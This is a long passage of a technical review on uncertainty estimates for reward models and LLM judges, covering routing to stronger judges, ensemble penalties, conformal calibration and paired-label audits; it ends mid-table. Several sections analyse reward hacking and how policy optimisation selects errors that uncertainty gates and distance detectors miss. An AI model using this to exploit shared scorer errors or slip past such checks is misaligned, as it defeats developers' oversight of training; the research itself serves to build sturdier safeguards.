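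A more important gap is that neither the main text nor the appendix compares the SNGP score with the obvious alternative, a router that sends the pairs with the smallest margins. Xu and colleagues do show that, among pairs with similar margins, uncertainty was higher on the two benchmarks than on data from the training source. The score therefore contains information about where a pair came from that the margin lacks, but it is unknown whether it also contains extra information about errors.

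Comparing routing by small margins with routing by the SNGP score would test their reason for using the epistemic score alone. They treat the margin as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, so if they are right, routing by small margins should help less. Without that result, the experiment shows that the score is useful but not that it measures epistemic uncertainty.

The benchmarks also make the argument hard to test. They give every pair one correct answer, so they can't measure whether a router avoids pairs on which people disagree. The earlier results on questions with several right answers suggest that this could matter a lot.

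### A policy trained with the router

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train a policy. The policy wrote four responses to each of about 19,500 prompts, and either the reward model or DeepSeek-R1 made each comparison between them. The table gives the trained policies' win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, where other language models judge the responses. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for response length.

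| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard, by uncertainty | Arena-Hard, at random | AlpacaEval, by uncertainty | AlpacaEval, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.5% | 26.0% |

Uncertainty routing beat random routing in all six comparisons, but the gaps are small. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so they overlap in every row. Randomly routing 6.4% of pairs produced a worse policy than no routing, although it replaced some of the reward model's verdicts with those of a better judge. This suggests chance alone can move the result by a point or more. On MT-Bench, a third benchmark, random routing was slightly ahead at the smallest number of calls and behind at the other two.

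### Asking an LLM judge how sure it is

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares an uncertainty score with the margin, but for an LLM judge rather than a reward model. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. In the main experiment, this captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection.

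Landesberg then tested how to choose which of 500 prompts to pass to a more reliable source if the budget covers a quarter of them. One router chose the prompts with the smallest margin between the two highest scores. Another chose the prompts for which the judge stated the widest 95% intervals around its scores.

| How the router chose prompts | Average quality of the kept response | Share of the possible gain |
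|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| With perfect knowledge of the gain | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin did poorly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, and the two highest scores for a prompt were tied 99% of the time. The margin was thus almost always zero and could rank almost nothing. Reward models output continuous scores that rarely tie, so this result does not fill the gap left by Xu and colleagues.

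The more interesting finding concerns why the intervals helped. The expected gain from consulting the better source is

probability that the judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong.

Across prompts, interval width correlated at only 0.08 with whether the judge was wrong. Among the prompts where it was wrong, width correlated at 0.34 with the size of the loss. The intervals mostly identified mistakes with large losses and were poor at separating right choices from wrong ones.

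Landesberg found the same with a score that needs no stated interval, the standard deviation of five scores the judge gave each response. Its correlation with the gain was 0.26, the same as for the interval width. When Landesberg sorted the prompts into five groups by standard deviation, the groups with more variation tended to have slightly fewer errors, but those errors were much more serious. Either score would therefore do little to help a gate that withholds verdicts to keep the error rate down, even though both are useful to a router.

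Asking for an interval makes the judge write more, so the benefit might have come from the extra reasoning. Landesberg checked this on 300 prompts by having the judge reason step by step before scoring. Accuracy fell from 39% to 35%, and the margin was still useless for routing.

The 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the reference value only 74% of the time. Widening them all by the same factor could fix the coverage but would not change how the prompts rank by width, so a router that selects the prompts with the widest intervals would make the same choices. Recalibration matters more for a gate with a fixed threshold, but it may not carry over to new tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence did not test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

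Jung and colleagues replaced stated confidence, which had been a poor guide to errors, with "simulated annotators". *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) builds on this method. The judge sees a few examples of one person's preferences and gives a verdict, then repeats this with examples from other people. Agreement between the verdicts serves as the confidence score. Because one model produces all the verdicts, the score measures how much they depend on the examples. An error that the model makes regardless of the examples will therefore receive a high confidence score.

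### Does the epistemic part beat simpler rules?

Lail tested the split more directly on ChaosNLI, a data set in which many people judged how one sentence relates to another. The task was to decide which items most needed more expert labels. Ranking items by epistemic uncertainty made better use of the label budget than ranking them by total uncertainty, so removing the aleatoric part helped. But the epistemic ranking was no better than a simple rule based on counts, so the split wasn't needed to get this benefit.

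In their study of shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues used a trained detector to find the false claims that both models had accepted. They also tried two scores that need no extra labels: an anomaly score, which flags unusual cases, and the margin of the probes.

The anomaly score depended heavily on the data. With the two types of probe, its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.87 on Geometry of Truth, which contains simple factual statements, but 0.50 and 0.53 on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. The margin, which takes no extra work to obtain, was more dependable and beat chance in every combination of models and data. With the better type of probe, it also beat a detector trained on labelled examples of the same data, by 0.77 to 0.73. This is one study, and it tested factual claims rather than preferences, but it gives a reason to make comparison with the margin routine.

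Distance scores can also look better than they would in practice if researchers tune them on the labels they are meant to predict. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance over activations as a baseline for finding biased human feedback, and takes the activations from whichever of the language model's 32 blocks gives the highest AUROC. This is fair to the baseline when comparing methods, but someone searching for unknown biases would not know which block to choose.

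### Scores for single steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A developer can then ask which step is doubtful, but a good result on artificial data may not carry over to real solutions. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) divides uncertainty about a coding agent's work into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- ambiguity in the task, for which the system should ask the user;
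- variation between the agent's attempts, for which it should run the agent again and combine the results;
- the evaluator's lack of knowledge, for which it should withhold the verdict, pass the case on or collect data.

On synthetic data with known parameters, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.994 with the true values, and epistemic uncertainty was 8.1 times as large outside the range of the training data as inside it. On 499 real cases, the evaluator's forecasts had a low calibration error of 0.015, but their AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. For example, if 60% of attempts succeed, forecasting 60% for every attempt is perfectly calibrated.

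Withholding the most uncertain forecasts therefore barely changed the error rate of the rest. Such a score would be of little use to a system like *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which uses human labels to set a threshold that limits the error rate. The system of Jung and colleagues does the same. If the overall error rate exceeded the limit, no threshold would bring it down, and the system would have to withhold almost everything.

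Other methods learn how reliable each step's score is. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the model outputs a probability μ that a step is correct and a value κ that is higher when this probability is more reliable. The adjusted score is

μ − 0.5 √[ μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ].

A step with μ = 0.70 and κ = 2 scores 0.57, so it ranks below a step with μ = 0.62 and κ = 50, which scores 0.59. If κ were the same for every step, the order would hardly change, so any improvement in finding wrong steps must come from differences in κ. *DC-W2S* (2026) instead rates the training labels for each step. It rates a label as more reliable when several weak labellers agree on it and when they also judge similar steps consistently. Agreement and consistency can both be high when the labellers share a bias.

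Step-by-step reward models have a further source of error that comes from the meaning of their labels. A common label for a step is the chance that a policy will reach the right answer if it continues from there. This chance depends on the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore splits the error in a step's score into two parts:

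score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the chance of success for the policy that produced the labels and q₂ is the chance for the policy now in use. The paper relates the first part to epistemic uncertainty and calls the second policy uncertainty.

Suppose the labelling policy would succeed from some step 80% of the time and the current policy only 50%. A reward model that has learned its labels perfectly scores the step 0.80. The first part of the error is zero, but the score is still 0.30 too high. An ensemble trained on the same labels would agree on 0.80, and the step need not look unusual, so neither disagreement nor distance would flag the error. In the paper's experiments with a weak policy, the scores were too high on average even for familiar kinds of problems, and by more on an unfamiliar set.

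## Does the flag survive when a policy is trained against the reward?

During policy training, the gate affects which responses the policy produces, whereas the responses in a fixed test set were chosen without regard to it. The policy learns to make fewer of the errors that the gate catches, because they earn little reward, and more of the errors on which the scorer is confident, because those pass the gate and earn a lot.

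Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimise against a reward model, can quickly select errors that the uncertainty flag misses. The policy writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses exploit an error that the members of an ensemble disagree about, 0.1% exploit an error that all of them share, and both kinds outscore every other response. A gate based on ensemble disagreement discards the first kind but passes the second, so the system can still select a response that exploits a shared error.

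| Responses to choose from | Chance of keeping an error, no gate | Chance of keeping an error, with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On a random sample, this gate catches ten errors in eleven. Under selection, it only delays the problem, because the error rate reaches the same level once there are about eleven times as many responses to select from. The gate would still work if the confident errors scored lower than good responses, or if the policy could never produce them. Reinforcement learning makes the second condition less reliable, because it changes the policy step by step and can lead it to responses that the original policy would almost never write. Xu and colleagues' router is subject to the same selection, since it sends its strong judge only the pairs it marks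 as uncertain.

### Three rules and one formula

A gate can also act through the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance between members, where the developer tunes λ.

The mean gives limited protection, because one member that badly overrates a response pulls the average up. The minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The variance rule lowers the reward wherever the members disagree. The minimum and the variance rule require scores with a common offset, so *Helping or Herding?* used the same centring term as *RewardUQ*.

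Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They start from the usual training objective, with β as the weight on divergence from the reference policy. In place of a single score they put a distribution p of possible rewards for the response, such as the members' scores. An imaginary adversary may then replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p. The policy receives the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

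r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) } = −β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β), so low scores count for more. When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expression becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

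This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), so λ needs no separate tuning. For simplicity, the paper uses the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's penalty, but notes that the two values could differ.

β also determines how strongly the policy reacts to a difference in reward. In the best policy under this objective, a reward advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(Δ/β).

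With β = 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. Five ensemble members score two answers to the same prompt. One answer exploits an error that all five share, and they give it 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The other is sound but unusual, and they give it 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The reference policy generates both equally often.

| Rule | Exploiting answer | Sound answer | Odds for the exploiting answer |
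|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.000 | 1.500 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Exact formula | 1.996 | 1.079 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 1.995 | 0.875 | 9.4 to 1 |
| Minimum | 1.900 | 0.500 | 16 to 1 |

The mean reward is already higher for the wrong answer, and every correction for uncertainty widens the gap. The corrections subtract almost nothing from the answer that exploits the reward, because the ensemble members give it similar scores, but they subtract a lot from the sound answer, because the members were trained on few answers like it.

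The penalty works when only one member errs. Suppose a bad answer scores 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while a good one gets about 1.5 from every member. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, but its scores have a variance of 3.2, so the penalty lowers its reward to −1.4 and the good answer wins. However, no member scored the bad answer below 1, so the scores don't justify a reward as low as −1.4. Hahami and colleagues point out that the normal approximation can fall below the minimum score when β is small. The exact formula gives 1.11 here, which also puts the good answer first.

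Small ensembles estimate the variance badly. For normally distributed scores from M members, the estimate's relative standard error is √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five members. If the true variance of the sound answer's scores is 0.625, an estimate one standard error away would be 0.18 or 1.07. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members.

Optimisation turns this imprecision into another source of confident errors. With five members, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance about 1.8% of the time, because the five happen to agree. That hardly matters on a test set, but training can favour overrated responses that go unflagged for this reason. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because small ensembles estimate the finer details of the distribution even less well.

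They also state that the whole approach depends on the variance tracking true epistemic uncertainty. They suspect that tuning λ partly compensated for poor calibration in earlier work. Their derivation doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution p could describe the members' epistemic uncertainty or the annotators' differences in taste, and the formula would penalise both alike.

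### An ensemble judged by a larger network

The best early results for these penalties came from Coste and colleagues, who used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of responses. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised against the five, using best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and, separately, training policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their main concern was overoptimisation, in which the small models' reward keeps rising while the large model's reward starts to fall.

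With best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised final performance by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty on divergence from the original policy. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

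This is good evidence for conservative rewards, but it does not test the split, because the study had no separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to compare with the variance between members. With clean labels, even the plain mean improved results by up to about 30%, so much of the benefit came from averaging.

The experiment may also have undercounted shared errors. The five members started from the same pretrained model, which should have made them prone to such errors, but the judge was also a fine-tuned language model. If the judge and the members all overrated long answers, for example, the experiment would have counted those answers as good.

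### Why the pretraining seeds mattered

*Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, used human preference labels for two of its three tasks and reached a less encouraging conclusion. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

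On familiar test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, both on Reddit summaries and on chatbot dialogues. Models from the same pretraining run as the one making the selection scored its choice much higher than models from different runs did. This gap did not disappear in larger models.

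This is probably because pretraining determines most of the features that fine-tuning can use. Suppose a pretrained model has a feature that responds to confident phrasing, and good responses in the preference data tend to be phrased confidently. Every reward model fine-tuned from that pretrained model can learn to use confident phrasing as a shortcut. A model from another pretraining run may represent the same text differently, so the shortcut may be weaker or take another form. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore measures uncertainty about how to use one set of features, but not uncertainty about the features themselves.

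The researchers built ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their pretraining seeds or their fine-tuning seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. Both kinds of ensemble led to better policies than single reward models, and those with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. But the policies still showed reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't respond to the user.

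Using different pretraining seeds for the ensemble members cannot remove a pattern that they all learn from the same preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a formal version of this. Training on the ensemble leads towards the policy that the true reward would produce if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, training converges to the best policy for the biased average, and adding members only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

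*Helping or Herding?* found that as policy training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the penalty on divergence was weak. A gate could therefore use rising disagreement as a warning that the policy is moving towards responses for which the reward is unreliable. In that test, however, a single reward model supplied the reward, so training did not push the policy away from responses that the other models scored poorly. When the whole ensemble supplies the reward and the developer penalises disagreement, training pushes disagreement down, which can remove the warning.

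Papers disagree about the best rule for combining an ensemble's scores. *Helping or Herding?* found that taking the minimum worked less well than the other rules, while *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum because it is simpler and better at limiting epistemic uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly in small or correlated ensembles because it ignores every score except the lowest. *Scalable Ensembling* also saves computation by attaching several output layers to one shared network, but its ensemble then lacks the variation between pretraining runs that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*.

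### Penalties that work without the split

Later methods mostly penalise a single uncertainty number, and the benefit they report does not depend on whether that number is epistemic or aleatoric. For example, Lou and colleagues' ensemble is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but in policy training they used a single reward model and penalised the variance it outputs, which they call aleatoric. Without the penalty, the PPO policy beat the original model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Penalising responses whose variance exceeded a threshold improved this significantly. In a second experiment, with another training method, they kept only the half of the preference pairs with the lowest variance. Without this filter, the new policy could end up worse than the one it started from.

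Lou and colleagues attribute the gain to the filter removing responses unlike the reward model's training data. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to identify such responses, yet the estimate labelled aleatoric did so here. The experiments support the penalty, but they count against the idea that a gate needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also use both kinds of uncertainty interchangeably. Their method penalises a response's divergence from the original policy in proportion to the variance of its reward. They prove that this makes the trained policy no more likely to be worse than the original. The proof assumes that each reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with a mean of zero, which rules out shared errors.

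One experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with the method to 80 trained without it, using an ensemble of ten reward models. The method made training more predictable, reducing the share of policies that did worse than the original from 29% to 5%. The average reward hardly changed (0.34 with the method and 0.31 without).

Their other experiments replaced the ensemble with an LLM judge, which gave a range for how a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint of the range counted as the true reward. The range represents differences in taste, so the method penalised aleatoric uncertainty, and it again lowered the risk. But the errors in the reward averaged zero by construction and their variance was known exactly, so these experiments could not show what happens when a judge is confidently wrong.

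Suppose the two answers from the earlier example are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. If the method used their average variance of 0.315 for both, the best policy would write the exploiting answer 83% of the time. With their own variances, 0.005 for the exploiting answer and 0.625 for the other, the share rises to 92%, because the method barely penalises the policy for moving towards the exploiting answer.

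### A penalty that delayed hacking

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single number for both kinds of uncertainty. Its reward model is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the noisy-reward model described earlier, and it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The uncertainty of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses.

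The researchers tested how this number responds to label noise and to unfamiliar data. As they reversed a growing share of the training labels, it rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preferences became consistent. It was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, law and foreign-language data than on familiar chat data. Since both noise and unfamiliarity raise the number, a high value doesn't show which one is responsible.

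They then trained a policy with PPO and subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. With an ordinary reward model, reward hacking began at around 1,500 steps. With the penalty, it began at around 3,000, after the policy had reached a higher reward. Without the penalty, the reward model that estimates uncertainty did only slightly better than the ordinary one, so the penalty probably caused most of the delay. A penalty ten times as strong kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. They measured true reward with another reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data. Hacks that fool both models would go unnoticed, so hacking may have begun earlier than measured.

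The definition of uncertainty has an awkward property under optimisation. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d, the overlap is

exp(−d² / (8s²)).

With s = 1, a response whose mean matches the others has an overlap of 1. A response that scores 4 points higher has an overlap of 0.14, although the model is equally unsure of both estimates. The penalty therefore shrinks as a score moves further from the others, and hacking tends to produce such outliers. The effect weakens once the policy writes many similar responses, because they enter the comparison set, which consists of up to 10,000 recent responses.

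Average uncertainty rose and then fell during training. Sun and colleagues link this to a shift from exploring new responses to exploiting good ones. But uncertainty would also fall if the policy had settled on responses that the scorer confidently overrates. The uncertainty curve looks the same in both cases, so a developer could not use it alone to decide when to stop training.

### Calibration on data that the policy leaves behind

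Better calibration might seem to be the remedy. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals on held-out data so that they contain a chosen share of the true values, here 90%. They want to correct a weakness in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt:

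advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

In their example, a reward model gives a padded, repetitive answer 20 points and a helpful one 8. The group average is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the helpful one gets −0.15. Their method multiplies each advantage by a weight that falls as the interval widens. The padded answer loses nearly all of its influence if its interval is wide, but keeps nearly all of it if the reward model gives it the same wrong score with a narrow interval.

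The reported experiments use fixed data sets. On HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, the reward model explained 54% of the variation in ratings among the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. An ordinary reward model explained 36% on a random half. This result is useful for ranking, but it tests total uncertainty because the intervals cover both annotator noise and epistemic uncertainty. The abstract claims less reward hacking, but the paper leaves broader tests in policy training to future work.

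It also warns that the calibration could fail when the policy's responses no longer resemble the held-out data. Even before that happens, the guarantee allows one rating in ten to fall outside its interval and doesn't limit which ones. A policy trained for high scores will favour cases where the true rating lies below the interval.

### The one test that separates the two parts

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* is the only one of these studies to remove each part of the uncertainty in turn. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid, where the goal pays 10 and a trap offers a misleading reward of 4. The agent chooses actions by a discounted value,

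value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

where σₘ, the epistemic part, is the disagreement between five estimates of the action's value and σₕ, the aleatoric part, is the disagreement between three simulated annotators.

| Uncertainty used for the discount | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2 |
| Epistemic only | 4 |
| Aleatoric only | 9 |
| Both | 0 |

Measuring both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty without discounting the value left 13.5 visits, so acting on the estimates mattered more than having them. Each type helped on its own, epistemic more than aleatoric, and using both worked best. A defender of the split would predict this pattern.

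In the grid experiment, however, annotator disagreement marks the traps by design, because one annotator has a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, disagreement came from a minority with much more at stake. For the formulaic answers in *Helping or Herding?*, nothing suggests that annotators disagreed especially strongly about the flaw. The grid experiment shows that two signals are better than one when each already points to the errors.

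However, the discount may have prevented hacking partly by keeping the agent from reaching the goal. The agent that used both parts had an average true return of −4.0. An agent that never reached the goal would get exactly that, because each step reduces the return by 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. The paper describes the agent as converging on the goal, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The paper also tests the combined method on simulated walking robots, but reports the separate effects of the two parts only for the grid.

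### Detecting a hack by its distance

Miao and colleagues, who found that hacked responses were outliers in their compressed features, use the Mahalanobis distance both as a statistic to detect hacking during training and as a penalty to discourage the policy from producing outliers. In both cases, they measure the distance from the original policy's responses, as before.

This approach tests whether hacking moves responses unusually far in features that predict preferences. It has no aleatoric part, so it does not test the split either. But it is a better candidate than disagreement for flagging the exploiting answer in the earlier example. If that answer relies on a trick the original policy seldom used, its distance can be large even though all five members agree.

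A penalty on distance still changes which errors pay. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.2 for each unit of distance.

| Answer | Score | Distance | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant hack | 2.0 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Sound but unusual answer | 1.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Mild version of the hack | 1.8 | 2 | 1.4 |

The distance penalty ranks the sound answer above the blatant hack, which the variance penalty did not, but the mild hack now ranks first. Miao and colleagues designed the penalty after finding that hacks were outliers, so their finding cannot show whether hacks remain outliers once training penalises distance.

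The detection statistic is less exposed to optimization because a developer can keep it out of the reward. Training then doesn't directly push hacked responses to stay close to the original ones, and a sudden increase in outliers is a reason to stop and read what the policy is writing. Some selection pressure returns if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the statistic no longer flags a problem, because the runs they keep will include those with hacks it cannot detect.

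## What further evidence would make a flag trustworthy?

A developer can trust a flag after checking it against information that the scorer did not produce. One practical check is to collect a second label for pairs that already have one, which separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The other is to audit a sample of finished judgments using human reviewers or an answer key, which measures error directly and does not need the split.

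### Two labels for the same pair

Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for a large group of pairs that it cannot tell apart. People may be evenly split over each pair, or each pair may have a clear favourite that the model has not learned to predict. With one label per pair, half of the labels favour response A in both cases. Collecting more pairs with one label each would not distinguish the two cases, but having a second, independent annotator label the same pairs would.

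| True preferences in the group | Two annotators agree | Variance of the true preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| People split evenly over every pair | 50% | 0 |
| Half the pairs split 80–20 for A, half 80–20 for B | 68% | 0.09 |
| Everyone prefers A in half the pairs and B in the other half | 100% | 0.25 |

The variance in the last column measures what the model is missing. It is zero when 50% is the right answer for every pair.

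Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts both labels, and it sees the first label before it predicts the second. A model that already knows the preference rate gains nothing from the peek, so the amount by which the peek changes its prediction indicates how much it didn't know. Let m be the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A, and q the predicted chance that the second annotator does, given that the first did. The estimated variance is

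m(q − m).

The product mq is the chance that both annotators choose A. It equals the average of p² over the group, where p is a pair's true preference rate. Subtracting m², the square of the average p, leaves the variance of p. In the middle row of the table, m is 0.5 and q is 0.68, so the variance is 0.09.

If the model's predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, this variance equals the model's average squared error. So for any β, at most a share β of the pairs have a true rate further than √(variance/β) from the prediction. With a variance of 0.0025, for example, the true rate is within 0.16 of the prediction for at least 90% of the pairs.

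For yes-or-no labels, even a badly calibrated model can be checked this way. Code each label as 1 for A and 0 for B. For any prediction m, the product

(y₁ − m)(y₂ − m)

averages to (p − m)², because the noise in the two labels is independent and cancels. A held-out set of doubly labelled pairs therefore measures the squared error without any assumption about the model class. Johnson and colleagues use it to widen a model's stated uncertainty until their guarantee holds.

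This check catches the length-only reward model, which always predicted a 74% preference for the longer response and whose ensemble members all agreed. If 74% were right for every pair, two annotators would agree on 62% of the pairs. They agree on 82%, because people split 90–10 on each pair, sometimes favoring the longer response and sometimes the shorter. The model's average squared error is 0.10, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.32.

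However, the second label shows only that the model is missing something, not which judgments are wrong. Every pair still gets the same prediction and the same variance of 0.10, so a gate would have to withhold all judgments or none. To withhold only some, the developer needs a model that can distinguish between the pairs.

### Tests of the paired-label method

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The table compares each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error. The two should match.

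| Method | Estimated, standard | Actual, standard | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs of labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its estimated variance stayed the same. The other methods received the same two labels per image, but as separate examples, so the improvement came from keeping the labels together, not from having more of them.

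Another test used a small language model that answered questions about the digits of π, where many differently worded statements are true. It measured confidence as the probability of an answer divided by its probability after the model had seen someone else give the same answer. In theory this ratio never exceeds 1, and the rate of false answers is at most one minus the average ratio. This limit mostly held, but the ratio reached 10,000 or more for a few malformed answers unlike anything in training. The guarantee depends on calibration, which failed on the kind of input a gate is most needed to catch.

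### Giving the entropy split a meaning

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per item. It considers a model that predicts a distribution over possible preference rates, as an ensemble does. The model is higher-order calibrated if this distribution matches the actual spread of rates among all pairs that receive the same prediction.

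Both parts of the entropy identity then describe people as well as the model. The aleatoric part equals the average true noise in the group, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of the true rates from their mean. The proof makes no assumption about the data and also covers misspecified models. However, both equalities hold only on average over a group, not for each pair.

A developer can get close to this without retraining an existing model. The developer sorts the model's judgments into groups by predicted probability, collects several labels for a sample of pairs from each group, and records how often each combination of labels occurs. By the paper's bound, labelling about 1,000 pairs per group twice each brings the estimated distribution within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence, where the maximum distance is 2.

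Two labels are enough if one measures noise by 4p(1 − p), which is twice the chance that two annotators disagree. Entropy needs more. Compare two groups that both average 50%:

- half of the pairs split 80–20 for A and half 80–20 for B, for an average entropy of 0.72 bits;
- people are unanimous on 36% of the pairs, half of them for A, and evenly split on the rest, for an average entropy of 0.64 bits.

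In both groups, two annotators agree 68% of the time and three all agree 52% of the time. The groups differ only with four labels, where all four agree on 41% of the pairs in the first group and 44% in the second. In Ahdritz and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10H, the noise estimates kept improving well beyond two labels per image.

In that experiment, the images with the highest epistemic share were mostly taken from odd angles or closely cropped, and people recognised them easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though a few that looked clear also divided the annotators. A gate is supposed to separate these two kinds of image, and the labels support that separation here.

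A model can estimate the noise correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that if every item has one certain answer, a model that is always certain of a wrong answer correctly estimates the noise as zero. Higher-order calibration rules this model out because it also requires the predicted rates to be correct.

All of these results need independent labels. If one consistent annotator labels a pair twice, the labels always agree, and an even split in the population looks like ignorance. The same happens if both annotators come from one side of a hidden divide. Asking an LLM judge twice is worse still, because it repeats its own errors. A second label also costs as much as the first, so a fixed budget covers half as many pairs. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to balance labeling more pairs against collecting second labels, although a developer who only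 wants to check a gate needs second labels for just a sample, not the whole training set.

### Predicting error from audits

Repeated labels measure the error of a whole group of judgments. To find errors within the group, one can train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), define epistemic uncertainty as the expected loss of a prediction minus the expected loss of a perfect predictor. For logarithmic loss, this difference is the regret used earlier. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it includes errors from misspecification.

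Their method has three steps:

1. Run the trained model on held-out examples and record its loss on each.
2. Train an error predictor to estimate that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise.

The error predictor must be trained on held-out examples, because a model's errors on its own training data are too small and would lead the predictor to underestimate the uncertainty. The noise estimate can come from repeated labels. With two labels per pair, half their squared difference averages to p(1 − p), the noise under squared loss.

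The table applies this to the length-only reward model.

| Pair | Prefer the longer response | Expected squared loss | Noise | Difference |
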